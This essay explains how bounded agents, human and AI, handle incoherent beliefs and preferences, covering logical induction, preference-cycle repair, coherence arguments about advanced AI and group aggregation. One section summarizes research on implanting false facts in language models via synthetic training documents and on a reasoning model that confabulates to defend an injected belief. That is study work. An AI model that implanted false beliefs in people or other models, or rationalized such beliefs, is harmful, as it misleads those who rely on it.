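*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) limits the bettor's computing power instead of the number of statements. It studies how a reasoner should assign credences to mathematical statements that nobody had proved or refuted, such as the Riemann hypothesis. Each day, the reasoner posts a price for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if a given statement is true, while a slow process proves more and more theorems. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it, where "efficient" means that the trader's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

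This is a more reasonable demand than immunity to every Dutch book, which requires certainty about every logical truth. A logical inductor can be unsure of a theorem until someone proves it, but it can't keep making mistakes that are easy to find. For example, if its prices for two claims that clearly exclude each other always added up to $1.20, a trader could sell it one ticket on each every day and gain at least 20 cents a day forever.

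Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one giant trader, giving each a limited budget. On day n, it searches for prices at which the giant trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever is true. These gains never total more than a dollar, so no efficient trader can exploit the prices. A logical inductor also learns to use statistical patterns. If nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, for example, it will eventually have a credence of about 0.1 that any given one of them is a 7.

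A logical inductor's credences are fully coherent only in the limit, and at any given time they may be badly wrong. No general method can calculate how long it will take to become confident of a theorem. If one could, we could find out whether any statement was provable by waiting that long and checking the inductor's credence, and logicians have proved that no program can do this for every statement. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. Its existence proves that a limited reasoner can approach coherence, but it doesn't help an agent that has to place an order tonight.

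### Giving up coherence for accuracy

Thorstad's argument that bounded agents face a tradeoff applies to judgments of fact as well as to choices like the car buyer's. In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, he considers someone who judges which of two cities is larger by checking clues one at a time, starting with the most reliable. A simple rule is to stop at the first clue on which the cities differ. A more careful rule is to keep count and stop when one city is ahead by two clues. In this table, a higher number suggests a larger city.

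| Clue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The careful rule puts A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, which can't all be true. The simple rule gives the consistent order C, B, A, but it doesn't use the last three clues, which all favour A. Thorstad expects the careful rule to be more accurate in many situations because one unusual clue can't decide its answer, although he doesn't test this.

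Switching between methods can also cause inconsistency. Suppose you shop for your aunt and work out carefully which of two cereals she would prefer. You then rely on your memory for months, while her favourite gradually gets smaller and more expensive. When you think about it again, you decide that she would prefer the other one. Neither cereal has changed since last week, so your new judgment contradicts last week's. You could avoid this by using a quick, crude rule every week, but you might go on buying the wrong cereal.

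Thorstad argues that this is compatible with the result that, for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate whatever happens. On this view, the result compares finished sets of credences, whereas the tradeoff is between methods of producing them. The purchasing agent's credences of 0.4 in "late" and 0.7 in "on time" are less accurate than 0.35 and 0.65. But if the shipment is on time, they are much more accurate than the coherent credences of 0.9 and 0.1 that a cruder method might have produced.

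The agent could use the better method and repair its results afterwards. The repair takes extra time, and it isn't guaranteed to improve yes-or-no judgments. Whatever the true order of the three cities, at least one of the careful rule's judgments is right and at least one is wrong, and a repair might reverse a right one.

Coherence can also reduce accuracy if the agent can't change one of its beliefs. Daoust's *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality* describes Anna, who knows that a claim has a 0.6 chance of being true but can't lower her credence in it below 0.8. Coherence requires her to have a credence of 0.2 in the claim's negation, but the negation's actual chance is 0.4, so she would be copying the error in her first belief into her second. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.56 with the coherent credence of 0.2 and 0.52 with 0.4.

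### Editing the beliefs of language models

Language models are a useful test of belief revision because researchers can try to change a single belief directly. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the history of methods for doing this. ROME, an early method from 2022, treats part of the network as a memory and rewrites one association in it. Researchers used to check mainly whether the model gave the new answer, including to reworded questions, and whether unrelated answers stayed the same. Two later tests, MQuAKE (2023) and RippleEdits (2024), check whether the model also changes its answers about what follows from the new fact.

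*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains what RippleEdits tests. If researchers change a model's belief about who the musician Prince's sibling is, the model should also change its answer about the sibling's profession. Because Prince founded Paisley Park Records, it should also give the new name when asked who the sibling of the label's founder is. But it shouldn't change its answer about who Prince's mother was.

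Peter Hase and colleagues argued in 2024 that model-editing methods didn't meet the standards of rational belief revision. *BeliefShift* (2026) summarizes their argument as saying that the methods lacked the consistency and precision needed for trustworthy changes. *ThinkEval* (2025) finds that edits often change one fact but leave connected facts that conflict with it. It proposes that an edit succeeds to depth n if the model can't deduce the old fact from its remaining knowledge in n steps or fewer, a standard that resembles contraction for a bounded agent.

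In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a model can believe an implanted falsehood. They gave 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by three methods: prompt instructions, direct edits to the network, and training on 40,000 artificial documents that treated the falsehood as true. They then checked whether the model applied each falsehood to related problems and defended it when challenged.

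Direct edits worked poorly throughout. Prompts influenced the model's reasoning, but the model often abandoned the false belief when challenged. Training on documents worked best. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might use that belief when estimating how much a bakery spends on maintaining its ovens.

Even this method often failed when the falsehood contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The training had created an inconsistency between two uses of the same belief. The claims that conflicted with the most other knowledge were the hardest to implant, which resembles entrenchment. These experiments may therefore exaggerate how hard it is to correct a real error, because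 the rest of the model's knowledge would often support the correction.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) found similar gaps when it tested edited models on questions that combined the new fact with another fact the model already knew. After ordinary training on the new fact, three models each answered only about 30% of these questions correctly. The paper attributes this to training storing the fact in a form that the model can give as an answer but can't easily use as a step towards another answer. With a new editing method that avoided this problem, the models did better than the unedited models had done with their original facts. Incomplete revision is therefore partly due to the editing method, and better methods can reduce it.

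Correcting a model's answer may also leave its reasoning unchanged. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers gave a small reasoning model a false belief about what the user had asked for, such as a reply in French. After a specific correction, the model answered in English, but its written reasoning still contained the false belief. The published examples are one representative run for each kind of request, so they don't show how often this happens.

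Models can also fail to revise when the change is in the prompt. *DeltaLogic* (2026) gave small models logic problems and then slightly changed a premise. Some models kept their old answers, and others became unsure even when the new premises determined the answer. AGM's requirement of minimal change rules out the second failure, giving up too much, but not the first, changing too little.

### Which inconsistencies are cheap to tolerate?

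An inconsistency does little harm if every reasonable repair would lead to the same decision. The purchasing agent's credences put the chance of a late shipment at either 0.4 or 0.3, depending on which one it uses. If a late shipment would lose it 100 and backup stock costs 35, that difference decides whether it buys the stock, so it should find out which figure is right. If the stock costs 20, it buys either way and can leave its credences alone, unless it also has to quote prices that people could bet against.

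Uncertainty about a logical truth that nobody has worked out also usually does little harm, because few others can exploit it. The agent should do the calculation only if the answer is likely to matter.

Contradictions between beliefs that the agent never uses together also do little harm, but that can change without warning. Suppose one part of a purchasing program assumes that deliveries take five days and another assumes ten. The mismatch may cause no problems for years, until a new plan relies on both assumptions. The agent can limit the damage by recording where each assumption came from, so that it can tell which one to change.

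Errors do much more harm in beliefs that support many others. An agent can ignore an error of 0.01 in a credence that it uses once. But if it makes an error of that size at each step of a hundred-step argument, the errors could add up to 1, and the premises would no longer guarantee any confidence in the conclusion.

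## How can an agent repair its preferences, and does it have a reason to?

An agent can break a preference cycle by reversing one of the preferences in it, but there may be no fact about the world that shows which one to reverse. The agent has a practical reason to repair the cycle if the cycle makes it lose something it cares about, and much less reason otherwise.

### Three ways to break the cycle

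The purchasing agent prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A. It has three minimal repairs:

| Preference reversed | New ranking |
|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |
| C over A | A, B, C |

Each repair keeps the other two preferences and ranks a different supplier first. The agent's contradictory beliefs about its Monday shipment also had three minimal repairs, but it could look for a departure record to find out which belief was false. With its preferences, the agent might know everything about the three suppliers and still have no evidence to look for that would show which preference to change.

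Dropping only one preference instead of reversing it doesn't help. If the agent gives up A over B and keeps the other two, transitivity implies that it prefers B to A. To leave a gap in its ranking, it has to give up two preferences. For example, it could keep only C over A and leave B unranked against both.

The agent could also take into account how strong its preferences are. Suppose it would pay 6 dollars to have A instead of B, 1 dollar to have B instead of C, and 2 dollars to have C instead of A. Reversing the weakest preference, B over C, puts C first. The agent could instead change the amounts as little as possible. Consistent amounts would add up to zero around the cycle, but these add up to 9 dollars. The smallest correction, measured by the sum of the squared changes, subtracts 3 dollars from each amount. A is then worth 3 dollars more than B and 1 dollar more than C, so A comes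 first.

The nearest coherent credences also depended on how one measured distance. But a later event, such as the arrival of a shipment, could show which credences were more accurate, whereas no later event will show whether the agent should have ranked A or C first.

### What could make one repair right?

Leonard Savage once reversed one of his own preferences and said he had "corrected an error". *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) quotes his explanation that in one important sense preferences can't be in error, because they are "entirely subjective", but in a subtler sense they can be.

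The error might be a conflict with the agent's deeper values. Haret and Wallner, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences* (2022), mention a long tradition in economics and philosophy of studying conflicts between what people prefer and what they are committed to, or would prefer to prefer. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes they didn't has a reason to change the desire for the cigarette, not the wish. But an agent's preferences about its preferences can also be cyclic, and it may have none about its preferences among suppliers. If it values suppliers only for what they deliver, better information might settle which preference to change, but then the fault was partly in its beliefs.

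Another possible standard is what the agent would prefer if it thought carefully and made no mistakes. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, apply this standard to people's investment choices and assume that reconsidered choices are closer to the ideal than first ones. That assumption is plausible when someone has misread a question. But the standard would settle the supplier cycle only if careful thought led to the same ranking wherever the agent started, which is not guaranteed.

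If there are moral facts, they rule out some repairs. It might be wrong to give the top rank to a supplier that uses forced labour, whatever the agent wants. But moral facts presumably don't determine which of three decent suppliers is best, so an agent with cyclic preferences among those three would still have three repairs to choose from.

The case for an outside standard is stronger for an AI, because it usually acts for somebody. Haret and Wallner describe a streaming service that ranks films for a user. The ranking is in effect a belief about what the user likes, and the user can correct it. The purchasing agent's ranking of suppliers could likewise be wrong about what its firm wants, and repairing it would then be much like repairing a belief. This holds only to the extent that the firm has settled preferences. The firm may never have compared the suppliers, or its departments may disagree,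 and somebody has to decide who speaks for it.

These objections narrow the claim but don't refute it. An agent can use facts to rank the repairs when its preferences are supposed to serve or match something else. Otherwise, it can consult only its other preferences.

### Belief revision for preferences

In the 1990s, Sven Ove Hansson, who had worked on belief bases, adapted the theory of belief revision to preferences. An agent revises its preferences when it takes on a new one and contracts them when it gives one up. Hansson also included two operations that change the list of options, one that adds an option and one that removes one. Removing an option can end a cycle. If supplier C goes out of business, the agent is left with only its preference for A over B and has nothing to repair.

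Lang and van der Torre, in *From belief change to preference change*, distinguish several ways preferences can change: the agent learns a new fact, the world changes, the agent itself changes, or the preferences simply change. They consider the first the most natural and build their theory around it. The supplier cycle doesn't fit that case well, since the agent can discover the cycle without learning anything new about its suppliers.

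*Efficient minimal preference change*, by Alechina, Liu and Logan, works out what a minimal contraction involves. In its example, Alice likes apples best, then pears, then oranges, then bananas. She learns that bananas are much healthier than apples and comes to prefer them. She therefore has to give up her old preference for apples over bananas, but it would still follow from her other preferences, through pears and through oranges. She has to break both chains, so she gives up three preferences in all. In general, the number of preferences given up is one more than the number of options ranked between the two.

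Alice can do this in more than one way. If she stops preferring pears and oranges to bananas, her new preference moves bananas from the bottom of her ranking to the top. If she stops preferring apples to pears and oranges, apples fall to the bottom. Both contractions are minimal because Alechina and colleagues measure minimality by the number of preferences removed.

Haret and Wallner study what could break such a tie. In their example, a streaming service believes that a user likes an arthouse film best, then a biopic, then a comedy. The user then reports liking the comedy more than the arthouse film. This is the supplier cycle with one of the three preferences fixed, which leaves two minimal repairs. The service can rank the comedy first, then the arthouse film, then the biopic, or it can rank the biopic first, then the comedy, then the arthouse film. Each repair reverses two pairs in the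 original ranking, while reversing the whole ranking would reverse three.

They prove that a large family of distance measures can't choose between the two repairs. Roughly, these measures treat all the films alike and count a ranking as further away when it reverses more pairs. The service also can't express the tie as a ranking with gaps. The two repairs agree only that the comedy beats the arthouse film, and a ranking with only that comparison would also allow the upside-down order, which is further away than either repair.

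To get a single answer, the service has to know which comparison the user holds more firmly, the arthouse film over the biopic or the biopic over the comedy. This ranking of comparisons plays the same role as entrenchment does for beliefs. But a belief can be entrenched because it explains a lot, and evidence bears on how much it explains, whereas the ranking of comparisons is just another set of preferences.

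### The cost of finding the smallest repair

If an agent has a strict preference between every two suppliers, it can easily check for a cycle by counting how many others each supplier beats. There is no cycle if all the counts are different. In the supplier cycle, each supplier beats exactly one other.

Finding the fewest preferences to reverse is much harder because cycles overlap. One reversal can break several cycles, and it can also create new ones. This search problem is called the minimum feedback arc set problem, and it is NP-hard even when the agent has compared every pair. With twenty suppliers, a brute-force search would have to try about 2.4 quintillion rankings.

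Giving up preferences follows a similar pattern. Alechina and colleagues have a method for removing one unwanted preference in time proportional to the number of options, but they prove that removing a set of preferences while giving up as little as possible is NP-hard. A bounded agent with many cycles will therefore often have to accept a repair that is small but not necessarily the smallest. It may give up a few preferences it could have kept, but that is a modest loss compared with continuing to search.

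### Does an inconsistent agent have a reason to change?

A money pump may not give an agent a reason to repair a cycle in its preferences. After three swaps, the purchasing agent is back to contract A, which it started with, and has 3 dollars less. But by its own preferences, each swap was worth more than the dollar it cost, so the agent could conclude that A with 3 dollars less is better than A, rather than that it has wasted 3 dollars.

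Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubts in a footnote to *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that an incoherent creature's own preferences necessarily give it a reason to reform. The problem gets worse if we take all the implications of its preferences seriously. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a box of bolts and $10, and also between a box of bolts and $12, however much it already has. Its preferences then imply indifference between $10 and $12 and, by repeating the trade, between any two sums of money. The agent can judge becoming less coherent to be an improvement just as well as becoming more coherent.

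This resembles the way every statement follows from a contradiction, and belief bases suggest an answer. An agent can give less weight to the preferences it infers than to the ones it holds directly. It prefers 12 dollars to 10 directly, and many of its plans depend on that preference. Its indifference between the two sums follows only from combining two prices for bolts, so it has a reason to revise one of the prices. This answer works because the agent holds its preference for more money more firmly than its prices for bolts. If the suppliers' contracts were free to swap and the agent cared about nothing else, it would have no such reason to break its cycle.

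Grace assumes in the rest of her essay that incoherent agents tend to want to reform. She describes three ways pressure towards coherence could act: on the agent itself, on whoever makes it, and through competition with other agents.

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021; main author Grace) lists four necessary conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent has to be able to detect the problem, the likely loss has to be big enough to be worth its attention, the loss has to motivate it to become coherent, and it has to be able to change its own preferences. The purchasing agent might fail any of these conditions. For instance, it may never compare its three preferences, or its developers may not let it edit them.

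An agent's makers can change its preferences even if the agent can't, but they want an agent that does what they prefer, which isn't quite the same as a coherent one. In Grace's example, you refuse to pay 13 dollars for a red ball, and your AI buys you one for 15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be coherent, since it can value red balls more on Tuesdays. You would still want to change it, because the two of you together are wasting money.

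An agent that repeatedly pays to trade around a cycle in its preferences will have less to spend than a rival that doesn't. Competition therefore favours coherent preferences about money and other things an agent needs to survive, but it would not eliminate a cycle that never loses the agent any resources.

Grace was replying to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A robot twitching on the floor, for instance, might want exactly that series of twitches. Grace answers that the pressure to repair preferences depends on the preferences the agent actually has. Her example is an assistant that signs you up for a gym at 5 dollars a week, pays 7 for an upgrade that adds morning classes, then saves a dollar by agreeing to go only in the evenings. The assistant may have wanted that exact sequence. But if it wants you to have a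 good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change, however its behaviour looks from outside.

She also expects reform to make agents more goal-directed in the ordinary sense. An agent that will trade a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a rate of about twelve rather than adopt some strange new goal. It will then want much the same things as before and waste less in getting them. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure to reform is. People still make incoherent choices in Allais's example after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, although, as she notes, engineers sometimes quickly achieve what evolution did not.

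### Will highly optimized agents be coherent?

A stronger argument, familiar in AI safety, is that sufficiently optimized agents will appear coherent to us. If a purchasing program kept paying to swap contracts in a circle, its developers would notice the bills, training would penalize it, or the program would detect that it was losing money. Any of these could lead to a correction, even if nobody cared about coherence. A process strong enough to produce an advanced agent should therefore remove any wasteful mistake that we can already predict.

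The argument covers only incoherence that leads to a loss and takes fewer resources to find and remove than it wastes. It also assumes that the optimization is general enough to reach every such fault. A developer might instead produce a powerful system by running a fixed method on far more computing power, and prevent the system from modifying itself. The conclusion is only that the agent will *appear* coherent, since a very capable agent might have faults that people can't find.

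Some people think even this expects too much. DragonGod (2023) argues in *Contra "Strong Coherence"* that animals, people and trained neural networks don't pursue a single fixed goal, but have many values that influence their decisions in different contexts. DragonGod describes these claims as low-confidence speculation. One commenter suggests that such agents would still tend to fix conflicts they noticed among the things they cared about, but wouldn't want to become utility maximizers in everything because that would mean giving up values they already had. Another points out that they might still build a separate system that maximizes a single goal, as people might.

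The commenter's account seems the most plausible for a bounded agent. It fits with harmless preference cycles persisting while harmful ones are removed.

### What people do when they see the conflict

Economists have tested whether people regard their own inconsistencies as mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed 110 people, mostly students, rules such as transitivity and independence. Participants could accept a rule, letting it make a later choice for them, or make that choice themselves. They then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked because they often lead people to break the rules. Anyone who had broken a rule they had accepted saw the rule and their conflicting choices together, and could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or do nothing. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

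About 85% of participants accepted each rule. To check that they weren't just agreeing with everything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose C over A". Only about 10% accepted those. But accepting a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. The table shows how they dealt with the conflicts.

| Rule broken | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
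|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| All opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. When someone's choices formed a cycle, the program let them rank the options or decline to. Among the 237 who returned for a second session a few weeks later, the share of possible cycles that occurred fell from 38.1% at the start to 5.3% at the end. Other inconsistencies, such as choosing differently when the same lottery appeared in another form, fell from 22.4% to 8.4%.

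Asking students to rank three options suggests that they ought to have a ranking, so the fall in cycles may partly reflect a wish to please. To check for this effect in the other inconsistencies, the researchers also asked students to reconsider pairs of choices that were already consistent. The students changed only 1.9% of those, compared with 46% of the inconsistent pairs. The students became more consistent without becoming noticeably more or less cautious on average, although the estimates of caution were imprecise.

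Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, later reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one rule at a time, accounting for the many choices each person made. People changed their choices to fit the standard rule significantly more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules: transitivity, and the rule that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on whether a third is available. Bayle and colleagues then tested the second of these on 451 new participants, who on average corrected 21% of their violations of it, against 7% for its opposite. This supports the original finding, although most violations remained uncorrected. The researchers found no such effect for independence, and they suggest that people may find its violations too complicated to recognize.

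Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, even for transitivity. They left out the opposite rules, which might have made the standard ones look better than they are, and let people reconsider all their choices, including the consistent ones. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting and following the rule, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting and still breaking it. Among the 237 participants in the main analysis, about 70% of the violations that fitted either description were intentional.

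Part of the disagreement probably comes from the lotteries. Herweg and colleagues chose ones where people might break a rule to avoid regret, and regret can produce a cycle. Suppose three suppliers would save the purchasing agent these amounts, depending on the price of fuel, and the three prices are equally likely:

| Supplier | Fuel gets cheaper | Fuel stays the same | Fuel gets dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
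| A | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| B | $30 | $20 | $10 |
| C | $10 | $30 | $20 |

All three save 20 dollars on average. But suppose the agent minds one chance of missing out on 20 dollars more than two chances of missing out on 10. It prefers A to B, because with B it could miss out on 20 dollars if fuel prices rise. For the same reason, it prefers B to C and C to A.

An agent like this could understand its cycle and decide to keep it. If it cares about which option it turned down, then having A after turning down B is a different outcome from having A after turning down C, and its preferences may not be circular once the outcomes are described in that much detail. Its choices alone wouldn't distinguish it from an agent that had lost track of its earlier answers, but showing it the conflict and asking it to choose again might.

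## What happens when the inconsistency comes from combining several people?

A group can have cyclic preferences or contradictory beliefs even if every member is consistent. In that case, repairing the members one at a time doesn't help. The group has to choose a method of combining their beliefs and preferences, and every method lacks some desirable property.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

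Suppose three departments of the firm rank the suppliers, and the purchasing agent prefers one supplier to another whenever most departments do.

| Department | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | A | B | C |
| Production | B | C | A |
| Quality control | C | A | B |

Finance and quality control prefer A to B, finance and production prefer B to C, and production and quality control prefer C to A. Each preference wins by two votes to one, so the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Any minimal repair of this cycle would overrule two of the three departments.

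Another way of voting might seem to be the answer, but in 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings meets all of these conditions when there are at least two voters and three options:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete and transitive ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
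- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- No single voter's preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting on each pair fails the second condition. Averaging each option's position in the individual rankings meets that condition but fails the fourth, so adding a new option can reverse the order of two existing ones.

The theorem also applies to one agent that weighs several criteria, if all it knows is how each criterion ranks the options. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat the criteria in a test of language models as voters. On questions about formal logic, they compared three older models:

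| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time taken | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

Most criteria rank GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues searched through sets of three criteria and found cycles like this in 51 of the test's 57 subjects. Ranking the models by average position gave no cycles, but in 44 subjects, adding a third model could make two others swap places.

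Gordienko and colleagues avoid the theorem's conclusion by dropping its first condition. Majority voting produces no cycles if the options can be arranged in a line so that each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. With three suppliers, this means nobody ranks the middle one last. The three departments don't fit the pattern, since each supplier is last for one of them. The test's criteria fitted the pattern in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and criteria that the researchers tried.

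A single agent can also avoid the inconsistency by measuring its criteria in a common unit. If the purchasing agent knows how many dollars it would pay to avoid a day's delay, it can convert every criterion into dollars and add them up, which always gives a consistent ranking. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers only methods that use rankings alone. The departments could do the same if they had a common unit for how much each of them cares, but they can't get one from facts about the suppliers.

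### Voting on beliefs

Voting can also make a group's beliefs contradict each other. Suppose three managers agree that the factory will stop if the shipment is late and stocks are low, and won't otherwise.

| Manager | Will the shipment be late? | Are stocks low? | Will the factory stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

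Each manager is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict the rule that everyone accepts. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a counterpart of Arrow's theorem for beliefs. If a method of combining people's beliefs has to work for any consistent individual beliefs, treat all voters alike and treat all statements alike, it can't always produce a complete and consistent set.

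The managers could vote only on the premises, that the shipment will be late and that stocks are low, and deduce from the results that the factory will stop. This overrules two of the three managers on the question that matters. Or they could vote only on the conclusion, but then the firm has a prediction without agreed reasons for it.

To compare the two methods, suppose each manager has a 70% chance of being right about each premise, independently of everything else. The firm's chance of reaching the right conclusion is then:

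| What is actually true | Voting on the premises | Voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises | 61% | 49% |
| Only one premise | 83% | 89% |
| Neither premise | 95% | 98% |

Voting on the premises predicts more of the stoppages that happen than voting on the conclusion does, but it also raises more false alarms. If a stoppage loses the firm 100 and backup stock costs 35, missing a stoppage is worse than a false alarm, so the firm should probably vote on the premises unless stoppages are rare. But voting on the premises also gives managers a reason to lie. Manager 2, who thinks the factory will keep running, can get the firm to agree by pretending to believe the shipment will be on time.

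### Repairing before or after pooling

Averaging people's credences avoids the discursive dilemma, because the average of several coherent sets of credences is always coherent. But the people may have incoherent credences to begin with. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, asks whether we should repair their credences before or after combining them.

In his example, two experts consider whether the next flu pandemic will happen in a given year. Amira has credence 0.5 that it will and 0.1 that it won't, while Benito has 0.2 and 0.6. We could repair each expert's credences by moving to the nearest coherent pair, measured by squared distance, which adds the same amount to both. Or we could rescale them, multiplying both by whatever number makes them add up to 1.

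| | Original | Repaired by squared distance | Repaired by rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.83, 0.17) |
| Benito | (0.2, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| Repair first, then average | | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.54, 0.46) |
| Average first, then repair | (0.35, 0.35) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The order of repairing and averaging matters if we repair by rescaling, but not if we use squared distance. Amira's credences add up to 0.6 and Benito's to 0.8. Rescaling first gives both experts equal weight in the average, while averaging first gives Benito more weight because his numbers are bigger. A health agency that starts a vaccine programme when the credence is above 0.52 would start it under one order but not the other.

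Rescaling before or after pooling does give the same result if we pool by geometric averages, which means multiplying the experts' credences in each outcome, taking the square root, and rescaling the results. If an expert's credences are all too low by the same factor, that factor cancels out of the ratio between the pooled credences, so it doesn't matter when we correct for it. Amira and Benito's pooled credences are about (0.56, 0.44) either way. *A little more on aggregating incoherent credences*, a blog post by Pettigrew, considers repairing and pooling in a single step by choosing the coherent credences with the smallest total distance from the experts' own. With squared distance, this again gives (0.5, 0.5). With the measure of distance that corresponds to rescaling, it gives (0.56, 0.44), which differs from what rescaling and ordinary averaging give in either order.

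With three or more outcomes, the order can also matter when we repair by squared distance and combine by ordinary averaging, because a repair can't push a credence below 0. Suppose one expert has credences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 in three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, and another has 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The first expert's nearest coherent credences are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so repairing first gives an average of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Averaging first gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.45), which we then repair to (0.35, 0.35, 0.3). The third outcome is therefore the most likely if we repair first and the least likely if we average first. Geometric averaging with rescaling gives the same answer in both orders in this example, but it may not when the experts also have credences in combinations of outcomes, such as "this year or next".

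Pettigrew finds no general reason to prefer one order of repairing and pooling, and treats this as a reason to choose methods for which the order doesn't matter. He allows that the cause of the incoherence might favour one order in a particular case. If we can still ask Amira where her 0.1 came from, we should probably repair first, because pooling would mix her mistake with Benito's opinion and make the mistake harder to find.

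### Coherent people who lose money together

Even when every member is coherent, averaging their credences can expose the group to a sure loss over time. *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) describes a company board considering two independent ventures, an anvil factory and a balloon factory. Half the board gives anvils a 2/3 chance of success and balloons 1/3, and the other half thinks the reverse. The board acts on the average of its members' credences.

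A broker offers a bet that costs 20,000 dollars and pays 37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both halves give this a probability of 5/9 (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3), so the bet is worth about 20,556 dollars to everyone, and the board accepts. A year later the anvil factory fails, so the first bet now pays only if balloons succeed. The broker offers a second bet, which costs 18,000 dollars and pays 37,000 if balloons fail. The board's average credence in that is 1/2, so it values the bet at 18,500 dollars and accepts again. It has paid 38,000 dollars and will get back 37,000 whether or not balloons succeed. If anvils had succeeded, the broker would have offered a second bet that paid if balloons succeeded, with the same result.

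The board lost money because it averaged its members' credences again after the news that anvils had failed. If it had averaged them once and then updated the average by conditionalization, its credence in balloons would have risen to 5/9. It would have valued the second bet at about 16,444 dollars and declined it. This method gives more weight to the members who predicted the news better. The pro-balloon half had given the failure of anvils a probability of 2/3 and the other half only 1/3, so the pro-balloon half would have counted twice as much. The drawback is that the board has to remember its members' earlier credences.

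Geometric averaging needs no such memory, because it gives the same result whether the members update before pooling or after. But it gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of 1/4, so the probability that exactly one succeeds is 1/2, although every member of the board thinks it is 5/9. The board would value the first bet at 18,500 dollars and turn down a bet that every member considers good. Russell and colleagues prove that no rule for pooling current credences can treat all members alike, treat all possibilities alike, keep every credence that the members share, and give the same result whether they update before pooling or after.

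### Agreeing for opposite reasons

The two halves of the board agreed about the first bet because their disagreements about anvils and balloons happened to cancel out. Agreement can be even more misleading when people also want different things. Suppose two men are thinking of fighting a duel. Each believes he has an 85% chance of winning, and for each, winning has a utility of 1, losing −5, and not fighting 0. Each man's expected utility from the duel is

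0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10,

so both want to fight.

No shared credence could make both men want the duel. If p is the probability that the first man wins, he favours the duel only if p − 5(1 − p) is above 0, so p must be above 5/6. The second favours it only if p is below 1/6. Whoever wins, their utilities will add up to −4. Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. The men's beliefs conflict and so do their wishes, and they agree to the duel only because the two conflicts cancel out.

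An adviser acting for both men might combine their beliefs into one credence and their utilities into a weighted sum, then maximize expected utility. To recommend the duel they both want, the adviser would have to side almost entirely with one of them. If the adviser adopts the first man's credence of 0.85, the duel has an expected utility of 0.1 for the first man and −4.1 for the second. The adviser would then recommend it only if the weighted sum gave the first man's utility more than 41 times the weight of the second's.

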